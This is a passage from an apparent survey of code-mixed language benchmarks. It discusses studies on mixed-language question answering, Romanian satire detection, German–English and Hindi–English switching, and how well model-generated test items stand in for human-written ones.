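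Neither baseline isolates the effect of mixing. If the score rose linearly with the share of English, it would be about 11.5 at 59% English and about 10.0 at 40%. The actual scores are 11.3 and 8.7. By this rough estimate, most of the loss comes from having less English in the question, but about a point remains unexplained in the questions that use the other language's grammar. This is only a sanity check, because there is no strong reason to expect a linear relationship.

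Scores from three Qwen models are more direct evidence that mixing languages lowers accuracy. Each model scored lower on mixed questions with the other language's grammar than on questions wholly in that language. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 10.4 on the mixed questions and 11.8 in the other language alone. Since the mixed questions replace some of the words with words from the models' stronger language, the lower scores mean that the models have some difficulty with the combination, unless the mixed questions themselves are of lower quality.

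Park and colleagues ran the same test on three more models, which they accessed through a commercial service, and averaged the scores over all four mixing methods.

| Model | All English | Mixed | All in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 20.8 | 9.3 |

The losses against English range from 1.88 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 7.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, but the results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to small open models. The choice of baseline also matters a lot, since Gemini has both the largest loss against English and the largest gain over the other language.

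### Correct answers in another language

Park and colleagues used a different marking method for these scores. They measured how many words an answer shared with an English reference answer, which can penalise a correct reply in another language. If the reference is "University of Massachusetts Amherst", the wrong answer "University of Massachusetts Boston" shares three of four words and gets an F1 of 75. The correct answer "Universidad de Massachusetts Amherst" shares two and gets 50, and the same answer in Devanagari gets 0.

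Park and colleagues don't report how often models answered in other languages, though the instructions told each model "Answer must be in English". Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, a benchmark mainly of Korean–English prompts, found that models frequently replied in Korean to prompts that called for an English reply, but that all five models complied almost every time when given such an instruction. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, found that a simple instruction had little effect on which language the models replied in after a user switched languages during a conversation. Park and colleagues' single questions are closer to the prompts in OLA, though several of their models are smaller than the ones tested there.

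The scoring method seems to affect the results. English grammar had an advantage of 2.6 points in Park and colleagues' results, which were scored by word overlap, but only half a point when Winata and colleagues' judge marked similar questions by meaning. Llama 3.3 70B, which was tested in both studies, did better with English grammar when scored by word overlap and better with the other language's grammar when marked by meaning. Replies in the wrong language could produce this pattern, since Oh and colleagues found that English replies became more common as the share of Latin letters in the prompt increased. Gemini's very low score on questions wholly in another language might have the same cause.

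Script can't be the full explanation, however. Most of the advantage of English grammar came from Korean, Chinese and Spanish. Bengali and Urdu also have non-Latin scripts, but for those languages, models scored slightly higher on questions with the language's own grammar than on questions with English grammar. The two studies also differed in their instructions, their samples and whether models could reason before answering.

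A better test would accept correct answers in either language. It could score answers by meaning, as CodeMixQA does, or include a reference answer in each language. *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2021) had already aligned 10,000 questions and their answers across 26 languages.

### Steering mixed questions towards English

Park and colleagues found that mixed questions closer to their English versions tended to lose less accuracy. The correlation between anchor bias and the change in score was 0.485 across combinations of model and mixing method. This doesn't show that a low anchor bias causes wrong answers, because questions with more English words would be both closer to the English version and easier for these models even if anchor bias had no effect. Toba Batak was also an exception to the pattern. Its questions had by far the highest anchor bias of the nine languages, but their scores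 were below average.

Changing the hidden states while leaving the text alone is a stronger test, and Park and colleagues did this with a method they call CANVAS. In the last 30% of layers, it averages the hidden states of the English tokens in the question, then moves each token in the other language part of the way towards that average:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × English average

The strength α ranges from 0.05 to 0.75 and is higher for questions that lean further towards the other language. The method needs no extra training.

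Steering raised the average score of all 13 models tested, from 8.8 to 9.6 overall. The improvement was largest for questions with the other language's grammar. Some individual answers improved while others got worse. Llama 3.1 8B corrected the year of a fire from 2019 to 1660 on one question, but replaced a correct 2018 with 2017 on another. Steering still added 0.4 to 0.5 points when Qwen3.5-9B had to answer in Korean or Spanish, with the reference answers translated to match.

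Altering the hidden states changes accuracy, but it is less clear whether moving them towards English is what helps. In the main experiment, pushing the states in a random direction added only about 0.1 points on average. But in a closer comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a random push as large as the real one raised the score from 6.81 to 8.18, compared with 8.75 for the full method. Using an average that didn't come from the question's own English words gave 8.65. Most of the gain on that model therefore didn't depend on those words, and a large part of it didn't depend on the direction of English.

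## Satirical sentences mixed by machine and checked by people

CodeMixQA's raters scored a sample of its questions without removing the bad ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the models' loss in performance came from poor mixing. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) mixed Romanian sentences with English, German, French or Italian, had people reject the implausible results, and tested models on both the full set and the approved items. The models they tested are newer than most of those in the earlier studies and include OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 families and Google's Gemma 4.

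The best models lost only one or two points on the full mixed set, but scored another 6 to 10 points lower on the approved items. Most of the larger drop is probably because the approved items all come from the same 50 sentences, rather than because machine-mixed tests overstate how well good models perform.

### The satire task

The sentences come from *SeLeRoSa* (Smădu, Iuga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier dataset of 13,873 sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites. A model reads one sentence and answers "satire" or "factual". Some items are easy, such as one in which drunks break a shale gas pipe and an excavator falls into magma. Others are nearly impossible to classify without the rest of the article. For example, "Totul din lemn, calitate norvegiană" ("all in wood, Norwegian quality") counts as factual, while a remark about getting more mobile data on a prepaid plan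 counts as satire. The dataset replaces names with placeholders, which removes a useful clue because satire often targets public figures.

At least three students labelled each sentence, and the majority vote decided the label. Any two students agreed 71.1% of the time, which means about 43% of sentences had a split vote, assuming three votes each. The reported human accuracy is 85.5%, but this compares each student with a majority that includes their own vote, so a new reader would probably do worse. GPT-5 mini, with 71.9% accuracy on the Romanian sentences, may therefore be closer to human performance than it appears.

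### Four ways to mix a sentence

Smădu and colleagues used four methods, here with English as the embedded language:

- Random replacement translates half the words, chosen at random, one at a time. The sentence about Norwegian quality becomes "Everything din wood, quality Norwegian".
- Phrase translation finds key words and phrases, translates some of them and puts them back. In "Ăla poate să destroy și șalele transplantate" ("that one can destroy the transplanted loins too"), only the verb is English.
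- Replacement of grammatical units translates a whole part of the sentence together, as in "Cât să mai răbdăm, that we are not made of iron either!" (the Romanian half means "how much longer must we put up with this").
- Generation by a model leaves the choice to Gemma 3 27B, with instructions to mix as a bilingual speaker would and keep most words in Romanian. The line about mobile data becomes "Deși sunt pe cartelă, after I consumam net, primeam another one".

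Gemma 3 27B also did the translating for the other three methods.

*Generating Code-Switched Text from Monolingual Text with Dependency Tree* (Gregorius and Okadome, 2022) is the source of the grammatical method. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree with one word at the top. In "your last report was more than two weeks ago", the top word is "was", and its two branches are "your last report" (three words) and "more than two weeks ago" (five). The program translates the larger branch, on the theory that a longer stretch is more likely to make sense by itself.

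This often works, but a translator that sees only part of a sentence can still mistranslate it. In the sentence about iron, the Romanian word "că" means "because", but the translator chose "that". Gregorius and Okadome found mixed Korean–English sentences with two subjects, because the translator had added an English "I" when the Korean half already contained the subject. Model-written text has the same kind of fault, as in "I consumam", where the Romanian verb ending already means "I".

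Researchers first developed the three rule-based methods to produce training data, for which rough text can be good enough. *Multilingual Code-Switching for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Intent Prediction and Slot Filling* (Krishnan, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used random switching to make a model less dependent on any one language. Phrase translation comes from *Offensive Content Detection Via Synthetic Code-Switched Text* (Salaam, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2022), which trained a classifier on the output but tested it on text that people had mixed. Smădu and colleagues instead use the methods to make test items, where a mistranslation can be counted as a model's error.

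All four methods also switch languages more often than people do. Random replacement switches at 44% to 48% of word boundaries and the other three at 16% to 30%, compared with 10% or less in real tweets.

### What each method cost

The 2,073 Romanian test sentences yielded about 99,000 mixed ones, with up to three versions of each sentence per method and language. The table gives zero-shot macro F1 on the original Romanian sentences, then the change in points under each mixing method. RoLlama 3.1 8B is a version of Meta's Llama with extra training in Romanian.

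| Model | Romanian | Random | Phrase | Grammatical unit | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | −4.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | −2.7 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | −4.5 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3 | −14.1 | −6.6 | −2.5 | −7.0 |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | −16.9 | −6.9 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | −18.8 | −9.6 | −8.0 | −15.7 |

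This is the study's most reliable comparison, because the same 2,073 sentences appear in every column. It suggests the losses in *Lost in the Mix* overstate the problem for recent models, at least on this kind of task. GPT-6 Luna lost less than a point on model-written text. Gemma 3 27B lost 15.7 points on mixed sentences it had written itself, so familiarity with the generator's style didn't help.

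Random replacement was the most damaging method for nearly every model, unlike in *Lost in the Mix*, probably because Smădu and colleagues replaced 50% of the words, while *Lost in the Mix* replaced about 20%. Since the amount of replacement could explain the damage, the table can't show that breaking grammar rules caused it. Comparing phrase translation with grammatical units is fairer because they replace similar amounts of text. Grammatical units harmed all six models slightly less, perhaps because they leave fewer switches and give the translator more context.

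Most of the extra errors were factual sentences that models labeled as satire. GPT-4.1 mini mislabeled 50.6% of the factual sentences in Romanian and 75.0% after random replacement. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 76.3% to 97.9%. These models seem to associate odd language with satire. GPT-5 mini mislabeled less than 30% of factual sentences in both conditions, but the share of satire it missed rose from 28.0% to 40.3% after random replacement, perhaps because scrambled wording hides the joke.

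Part of the rise in false alarms could come from the prompts, which told models they were experts on satire "in code-mixed sentences" and named the two languages. Smădu and colleagues say they added such details for the mixed text but otherwise kept the prompts mostly the same. In *Lost in the Mix*, similar wording changed some scores a lot.

They also report that insertions from French and Italian, which are closer to Romanian, caused fewer false alarms than those from English and German. The differences are small for the better models (44.3% for Italian and 51.7% for English on Gemma 4 31B), and RoLlama had its lowest false-alarm rate with English.

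### From 715 candidates to 391 approved items

For the human check, Smădu and colleagues randomly drew 50 Romanian sentences from the test set and collected the mixed versions of each. After they removed duplicates and failed translations, 715 candidates remained.

Four annotators, all proficient in Romanian and familiar with the inserted languages, saw each candidate beside its original and the original's label. They judged whether the candidate still fit that label (satirical or factual), whether the inserted part was grammatical, whether the meaning had survived, and whether the switch was plausible. They then voted to keep or reject it and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Before discussion, they agreed on 75.9% of the keep-or-reject decisions. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.52, indicating moderate agreement.

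They kept 391 candidates, or 54.7%. The most common reason for rejection was poor switching (63.9% of rejected items), followed by grammatical errors (34%) and lost meaning (26.9%). Only 8% of rejected items had lost their original label, which suggests that most faulty items in the full mixed set are still correctly labelled. However, the annotators knew the original label, which may have made them more likely to judge that it still applied.

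Of the approved items, 155 came from the model, 139 from grammatical units, 80 from phrase translation and only 17 from random replacement, which had an acceptance rate below 20%. A benchmark that weights all four methods equally therefore draws a quarter of its items from a method whose output people mostly reject.

### Why scores fell on the approved items

Three capable models scored lower on the approved items than on the full mixed set, even though the worst items had been removed. GPT-5 mini fell from 69.5 to 59.6, GPT-6 Luna from 67.0 to 58.1, and Gemma 4 31B from 68.1 to 61.8. The weaker open models changed by only about two points in either direction. Smădu and colleagues infer that the capable models "partially overreact to certain patterns of the synthetic generation".

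It isn't clear whether they mean patterns that help or patterns that mislead, but neither fits the scores well. If patterns in the synthetic text made the answers easier to find, the capable models should have scored higher on it than on plain Romanian, but they scored slightly lower. If the patterns misled the models, removing the worst of the synthetic text should have raised their scores. The same four methods also produced the approved items, so many of the patterns would still be there.

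A simpler possibility is that the 50 source sentences were difficult to begin with. In an appendix, Smădu and colleagues report scores on the original Romanian sentences, which can be used to check this.

| Model | Full set, Romanian | Full set, mixed | 50 source sentences, Romanian | Approved mixed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
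| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.0 | 63.7 | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| RoGemma 2 9B | 60.3 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 36.1 |

GPT-5 mini scored 11.2 points lower on the 50 original Romanian sentences than on the full set, and only another 0.5 points lower on their approved mixed versions. Gemma 4 31B shows the same pattern, scoring 7.1 points lower in Romanian and losing another 1.3 on the mixed versions. GPT-6 Luna is the exception, scoring 4.2 points lower in Romanian and losing another 5.8 on the mixed versions.

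The mix of methods in the approved set can also explain why the weaker models' scores were stable. Random replacement had hurt them most, and the approved set contains very little of it. Weighting each method's full-set score by its share of the approved items gives an expected gain of about 2.0 points for RoLlama and 1.4 for RoGemma, compared with actual gains of 2.2 and 1.8. These estimates are approximate because F1 scores don't average exactly. Llama 3.1 8B and RoMistral 7B also barely changed, but they gave unusable answers about a quarter of the time and their scores varied by more than 10 points between runs, so they provide little evidence either way.

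Still, the appendix doesn't establish how much mixing lowers accuracy on approved text. With 50 sentences, each one is worth two points of accuracy. GPT-5 mini got 62% of them right, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 74%, which includes its accuracy on the full set. The published ± values are much narrower, but they measure how much scores varied when the researchers reran the same items, not how much they might vary with other sentences. The 391 approved items don't solve this because they are versions of the same 50 sentences. Sentences with more approved versions also count for more, which may be why Gemma 4 26B appears to do 6.3 points better on mixed text than on Romanian.

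Another problem is that the class counts may be reversed. Smădu and colleagues report that 37 of the 50 sentences are satire, but only 40% of the test set is satire, and a random draw would almost never be that lopsided. Gemma 3 27B recognised about 96% of satire in the full Romanian set, so it should have been right about 77% of the time if 37 of the 50 were satire. It was right 42.7% of the time, almost exactly what its usual error rates predict if only 13 were satire.

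A reversal would matter because class balance affects macro F1 even when a model's error rates stay the same. GPT-6 Luna's error rates on the full Romanian set give a macro F1 of 68, but the same error rates would give about 62 if 26% of the sentences were satire. Its lower score on the 50 sentences could therefore come entirely from class balance, not from harder sentences.

The approved set has 218 satirical and 173 factual items, which is hard to explain even if the two counts were swapped. The class with 13 source sentences would need at least 173 approved versions, or more than 13 per sentence. But there were only about 14 candidates per sentence, and the annotators rejected nearly half of them. Until someone resolves these counts, the safest conclusion is that most of the drop for GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4 31B was present before mixing, and that GPT-6 Luna may have a real problem with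 the approved items. Scoring the 324 rejected candidates separately would better test the effect of human approval, since they come from the same source sentences as the approved items.

The same caution applies to the larger models, which Smădu and colleagues tested only on the approved set. GPT-5 scored 61.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 59.1, GPT-6 Astra 58.3 and GPT-6 Sol 55.0. Without Romanian scores for comparison, these figures can't show how much mixing lowered any model's score. They also aren't good evidence that Gemma 4 31B, at 61.8, handles mixed text better than GPT-6 Astra.

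### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning on the mixed training sentences raised the scores of every open model. Gemma 4 31B rose from 68.1 to 77.5 on the full mixed set and from 61.8 to 72.6 on the approved items. Gemma 3 27B rose from 37.0 to 75.4 on the full set and from 36.1 to 67.2 on the approved items.

Most of this improvement seems to come from learning the task, since fine-tuning on plain Romanian raised Gemma 3 27B from 49.9 to 74.3 on Romanian text, with no language mixing involved. After training on mixed text, the model had learned roughly how the students separated satire from fact. It labeled 26.1% of factual sentences as satire, down from 92.0%, though it also missed more real satire. Asking models to reason step by step was less dependable. It raised RoMistral by 11.5 points on the mixed set but lowered RoLlama by 6.7. On the Romanian sentences, RoLlama's reasoning led it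 to find irony in the harmless "Prompt, as always!"

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between Romanian and mixed text. But, as in *Lost in the Mix*, the same methods produced the training and test items, and here the source sentences also came from the same news collection. Smădu and colleagues cite earlier work in which satire detectors relied on cues specific to particular publications.

Results from Salaam and colleagues suggest that such gains may not carry over to text mixed by people. They trained a classifier on offensive posts mixed by phrase translation, then tested it on posts that bilingual people had rewritten in mixed language. It scored an F1 of 53 on English–French and 59 on English–Spanish, while a simple list of offensive words scored 66 and 67. On English–German, the classifier beat the list, 58 to 37. The classifier was much older and smaller than Gemma 4, so the comparison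 is loose, but Smădu and colleagues have no equivalent test on text mixed by people.

### What human approval leaves out

Annotators can remove bad sentences but can't add anything the programs never produce. They judged whether a switch was plausible while looking at the Romanian original, which is an easier standard to meet than whether anyone would have written the sentence that way. Excluding the few random items, the approved sentences still switch language at 19% to 29% of word boundaries on average, depending on the method and the language.

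The sentences are also limited because they come from news sites. A few are chatty, but the spelling is mostly standard and the names have been removed, so they are much tidier than social-media posts. Smădu and colleagues used synthetic text because public examples of mixed Romanian satire are so scarce. A Romanian living in Italy who jokes with friends online may mix the languages quite differently.

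## German–English posts written by models and by Reddit users

GPT-5.2 wrote the mixed questions in CodeMixQA, and Gemma 3 27B wrote or translated the inserted parts of the satirical sentences. If models mix languages differently from people, tests made this way may miss some of what makes real messages hard. To look for such differences, *German-English Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (Aksüt, Hillmann and colleagues, 2026) compares posts by Reddit users with posts from two 2024 models, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o family.

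The Reddit posts come from the corpus described in *The Denglisch Corpus of German-English Code-Switching* (Osmelak and Wintner, 2023). "Denglisch" is a nickname for German mixed with English. Osmelak and Wintner labelled the language of each word by hand in part of the corpus and trained classifiers to label the rest. Most of the switches in the corpus are therefore classifier estimates, and they note that the language of some words is hard even for a person to determine.

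### How similar the posts were

Two of the measures that Aksüt and colleagues used are close relatives of those introduced earlier. The M-Index, like CMI, describes how evenly a text is divided between languages. For two languages,

M-Index = (1 − S) ÷ S, where S = (share of words in one language)² + (share in the other)²

It is 0 for a text in one language and 1 for an even split. The I-Index is the same as the switch-point fraction, the probability that the language changes from one word to the next.

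The message about the cancelled meeting has 3 Hindi words and 6 English ones, so S is 5/9 and its M-Index is 0.8. The German–English tweet "And I said maybe etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei" has the same M-Index, with 4 English words and 8 German ones. But the tweet switches language at 1 of the 11 points between words and the message at 3 of 8, so their I-Indexes are 0.09 and 0.375. Aksüt and colleagues also calculated CESAR, another established index of switching.

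They then examined whether switches occur near words that both languages share, such as names and cognates (words with a common origin, like "Haus" and "house"). In the invented example "wir waren bei Starbucks and it was packed", the name might make the switch to English easier. Wintner, Shehadi and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Lexical Items as Triggers of Code Switching*, had found that such words trigger switches in people's writing, and that the effect depends on how far the word is from the switch and whether it comes before or after.

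LLaMA-3.3 and the GPT-4o model both came close to the Reddit posts on the overall measures, but their switching differed in diversity and complexity. LLaMA-3.3 was closer to the corpus statistics. The GPT-4o model switched more conservatively, and human raters found its posts significantly more natural and fluent. The GPT-4o model also reproduced the effect of shared words fairly well, while the effect was weaker in LLaMA-3.3's posts.

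So the model with the more realistic statistics produced the less natural posts, which is further evidence that matching the averages of real text doesn't make synthetic text realistic. The ratings also call for some caution. Raters asked to judge fluency may favour tidy writing, and many real posts are untidy, so a model could score well on naturalness without writing much like a Reddit user.

### Recognising sentences that people wrote

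Sterner and Teufel tested models on real and altered sentences and found evidence that they learn how bilinguals switch languages. Larger Llama models did better on German–English, and also on Spanish–English tweets and Turkish–German speech.

Human judgments make it less likely that this result comes from memorised tweets. Three bilinguals judged each of 335 German–English pairs. In 22 pairs, all three mistakenly chose the altered sentence, and the largest Llama model tended to prefer it too. A model that was only recalling tweets would have preferred the originals.

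The model's preferences also fit an old claim in linguistics that people switch languages less freely on grammatical words than on words with more content. In nine of the 11 language pairs, changing the language of a grammatical word, such as a pronoun or an auxiliary verb, affected the probability significantly more than changing the language of an adjective, adverb or verb.

Sterner and Teufel checked 100 German–English pairs and found that 84 contained genuine, understandable code-switching. About a quarter of those 84 had a processing error that made the altered sentence easier to identify. Other errors could lead a model to prefer the altered sentence. In one pair, the altered version had better spelling because the program had replaced the misspelt English word "belive" with the German "glauben". The test also excludes switches next to nouns, although single nouns are among the most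 common insertions.

More importantly, choosing between two finished sentences is easier than writing one. A model could recognise a natural switch and still rarely produce it.

### Choosing between a Hindi verb and an English one

Hindi speakers can often choose between a Hindi verb and an English one. "They are dancing" can be "wo naach rahe hain", with a Hindi verb, or "wo dance kar rahe hain", with an English verb followed by a form of "karna" ("to do"). Both are grammatical, but speakers prefer English for some verbs and Hindi for others, which makes the choice a useful test of finer preferences.

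In *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*, Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) collected 699 ratings from 14 native Hindi speakers on 30 such verb pairs. The speakers clearly preferred the Hindi verb in 13 pairs (including "tear") and the English verb in three (including "kiss"). They had no clear preference in 12 pairs (including "change"). The ratings for the other two had several peaks, which could mean that groups of speakers differed.

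Seven open models then scored 4,279 verb pairs by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Each pair appeared in five short sentence templates and three ways of writing Hindi. A model counted as preferring Hindi for a pair if the Hindi version had lower perplexity in most of these 15 conditions. Only the 30 pairs with human ratings can show whether the models' preferences matched those of speakers.

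The models labelled each of 30 verbs as Hindi, English or either. They were right on 20% to 40% of the verbs, and none differed significantly from a random baseline. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Answering "either" every time would have been right on 47% of the verbs (14 of 30). Llama 3.1 70B chose Hindi for 23 verbs, while Sarvam-1, a small model trained on a lot of Indian-language text, chose English for 20.

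A model that leans towards one language overall might still capture some of speakers' preferences, since it could rank the verbs in a sensible order but put the dividing line in the wrong place. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to predict these preferences from the models' scores, without retraining the models. At separating the 13 Hindi-preferred verbs from the rest, the best classifier for each model reached an F1 of 81 for Sarvam-1, 61 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 30 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the classifiers had to predict all four types of preference, the best macro F1 was 43.

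The 81 is optimistic because the researchers picked the best result from many combinations of sentences and scripts and had no separate data to confirm it. Speakers also varied a lot in their own ratings, which limits how well any model could do. Still, these results suggest that a model's ordinary probabilities may not reflect speakers' preferences, even where the model holds some information about them. That matters for test items because a model generates text from those probabilities.

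### English terms and stories in Chinese

Chinese programmers and AI researchers often keep English terms such as "logits" in Chinese sentences. In *ChiEngMixBench*, Yang, Wang and Luo (2026) took sentences with such terms from two Chinese websites and paired them with versions that used a Chinese equivalent. After an automatic check, they had 1,167 pairs that differed almost only in the term.

The writers had used the English term in every pair, but nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters gave the English version a higher average probability per token in only 5.6% to 19.9% of the pairs.

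Two features of the test make this apparently strong bias against mixing hard to interpret. The set contains no sentences in which the writers had chosen the Chinese term, so it can't show whether the models prefer Chinese too often overall. The scores are also averaged per token, so if two sentences have the same total probability, the one that a model splits into more tokens gets the higher average. Sterner and Teufel decided against this kind of length correction because earlier work had found it ineffective.

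The models' writing may not match these probabilities. Yang and colleagues also asked 12 systems 32 technical questions and scored the answers from 0 to 5 for similarity to the style of the source text. The smallest Qwen model scored 4.17, close to GPT-4o's 4.36, although its probabilities had favored the English term in only 13.6% of pairs. The style score is a poor guide to overall quality, however. When people compared 77 pairs of complete answers, the score predicted which one they would find more idiomatic at a rate close to chance.

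In a newer test, *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 12 recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote Chinese stories with switches into English. Two models scored each switch out of 5. In the shorter stories, the averages were 4.98 for whether the character could plausibly use English, 3.26 for whether the switch suited the moment, and 3.23 for whether it added anything. The models rarely gave English to a character who wouldn't know it, but were much less successful at giving the switch a purpose.

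Jiang and colleagues also compared 72 switches with Chinese-only alternatives. The judges preferred the switched version 57% of the time when the switch had scored high for adding something, but only 30% of the time when it had scored low, with another 49% called ties. Both judges were among the 12 models tested, though their overall scores agreed well with those of human raters. The results compare the models with each other rather than with bilingual authors, and about 82% of the prompts came from a synthetic source, so even this recent benchmark provides little evidence of how closely the models' switching resembles people's.

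### Training a model on people's own sentences

One remedy is to train the generator on natural examples. In *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025) selected Spanish–English posts from LinCE with at least two words in each language and used a model to translate them into English. They then fine-tuned other models on 10,703 of these pairs to produce the original human-written mixed sentence from its English translation.

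Fourteen annotators compared the results with human-written sentences and with the output of two larger models given only five examples. The table converts the published points into the share of comparisons each version won, counting a tie as half a win. NLLB is a translation model.

| Source of the mixed sentence | Social-media posts | Literary texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 53% | 56% |
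| Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 49% | 42% |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 46% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five examples | 38% | 33% |

After fine-tuning, a small model did better than GPT-4o, but sentences written by people were still clearly better, especially in the literary texts, which were unlike the training data.

Part of the benefit was that the fine-tuned models switched languages when asked. Of GPT-4o's 50 errors on the social-media posts, 45 involved code-switching, and it often wrote the whole sentence in one language. Such sentences would usually lose, because the annotators were told to consider the presence and naturalness of switching before anything else.

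The fine-tuned Llama models made few errors of this kind but more errors in meaning. One turned "because they got hurt" into "because me dolieron", which has a different meaning. This is a serious drawback for benchmarks, because a test item is useless if its meaning changes and its answer no longer applies. Natural training examples make the switching more realistic, but someone still has to check the content.

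A model can't reliably do that checking. As a judge, GPT-4o ranked the human-written sentences first, followed by its own output and that of Llama 3.3 70B, the two that human annotators had ranked last. Its scores correlated with the annotators' at only 0.35. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) likewise found that a model judge overestimated the quality of generated Mandarin–English text. Filtering with such a judge, as Yang and Chai did for CodeMixBench, could therefore keep the fluent sentences and remove some of the more realistic ones.

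Standard automatic measures, which compare a generated sentence with the one a person wrote, are no better. On the literary texts, copying the English input unchanged scored higher than any model's attempt at code-switching.

### Whether model-written tests are too easy

A test written by a model may leave out the patterns of mixing that models handle poorly. None of these studies tested this inference. It holds only if models rarely produce certain patterns that people use and also interpret those patterns less accurately. The comparisons of generated and human text support the first condition. The second is much less certain, because a model might assign a low probability to a switch and still interpret the sentence correctly.

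The closest direct evidence comes from English-only tests. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and the other about quantities. Many of the generated items met the original guidelines, and researchers who compared edited passages generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones. But the generated tests were easier for models than the human-written tests, and the models ranked differently on them. Checking that generated items are valid therefore doesn't ensure that they are as difficult as human-written ones.

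Mixed text could behave differently, because models that generate it also add difficulties that people don't. Gemma 3 27B's losses on the satirical sentences showed that a model's own output isn't necessarily easy for it. Other habits of these models would make a test easier. *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024) found that machine-mixed Korean–English text sometimes repeated the same meaning in both languages, which people don't typically do. A model that missed a word in one language could then get its meaning from the other.

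A proper test would have bilingual people and several models each write a mixed-language version of the same questions. Other bilinguals would answer both sets to confirm that the questions still made sense. If models did worse on the human-written versions while bilinguals did equally well on both, that would support the inference. The test would also need versions with corrected spelling, since otherwise typing errors could explain the difference. Using several models to write the questions would show whether a model has an advantage on text it wrote itself.

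## Hindi–English social-media text: training on a benchmark and testing on new text

Hindi–English is the most studied mixed language pair, and researchers have labelled several large collections of Hindi–English text, many drawn from social media. A model trained on part of a collection usually does well on the rest, but it may do worse on posts from another platform, region or year, a problem known as domain shift.

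### Small trained models and large prompted ones

In 2023, large models given only a prompt handled mixed text worse than much smaller models trained for the task. *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers* (Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuned models of up to 1.2 billion parameters with models that had no extra training on the tasks, namely GPT-3.5 Turbo and open models of up to 13 billion parameters.

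| Hindi–English task | Best fine-tuned model | Best open model, prompted | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the language of each word (F1) | 86.7 | 19.6 | 80.2 |
| Translating into English (BLEU) | 31.9 | 19.3 | 27.6 |
| Summarising chats in English (ROUGE-L) | 40.1 | 30.7 | 25.1 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much a model's text overlaps with a reference translation or summary. Zhang and colleagues described GPT-3.5 Turbo as comparable to the fine-tuned models on every task except translating into mixed text, but its summaries scored 15 points below the best score.

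For word labelling, the models had to list every word with a tag in a set format, and all the open models scored zero without examples. Even with five examples, one model put "we the fans" under a single tag and left out "luv". The open models' very low scores therefore don't mean that they couldn't tell Hindi from English. The summaries are better evidence that mixing itself caused difficulty, because the models consistently did better with English versions of the same chats.

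Prompted models have improved a lot since 2023. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 92.7 on word labelling with no examples, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 89.3 with one example. These scores come from a different collection than the 2023 scores, so the comparison is rough.

Fine-tuning still has an advantage on some tasks. *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of Hindi–English posts that readers had labelled positive, negative or neutral. Llama scored 40 and 39 with only a prompt, while XLM-R, a far smaller model from 2020, scored 62 and 63 after fine-tuning. Giving Llama up to 20 examples barely helped. The advantage persists with some newer models, as fine-tuning on synthetic satire raised Gemma 4 31B's score well above GPT-6 Luna's.

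### How COMI-LINGUA was made

The 2025 word-labelling scores come from Sheth, Beniwal and Singh (2025), in *COMI-LINGUA*, which presents a Hindi–English dataset of 125,613 labelled items. It covers five tasks, with about 25,000 items each:

- labelling each word as Hindi, English or other;
- identifying the matrix language of a sentence;
- finding names, dates, hashtags and similar items;
- labelling parts of speech;
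- translating into English and into Hindi in both scripts.

Much of the text isn't from social media, although the labels allow for hashtags and emojis. Sheth and colleagues split articles from news portals and official archives into sentences and kept those with a CMI of at least 9. This threshold is low, since one English word in an eleven-word Hindi sentence is enough to meet it. They then added mixed text from earlier datasets and an online collection of YouTube transcripts, partly to get more sentences that use both scripts.

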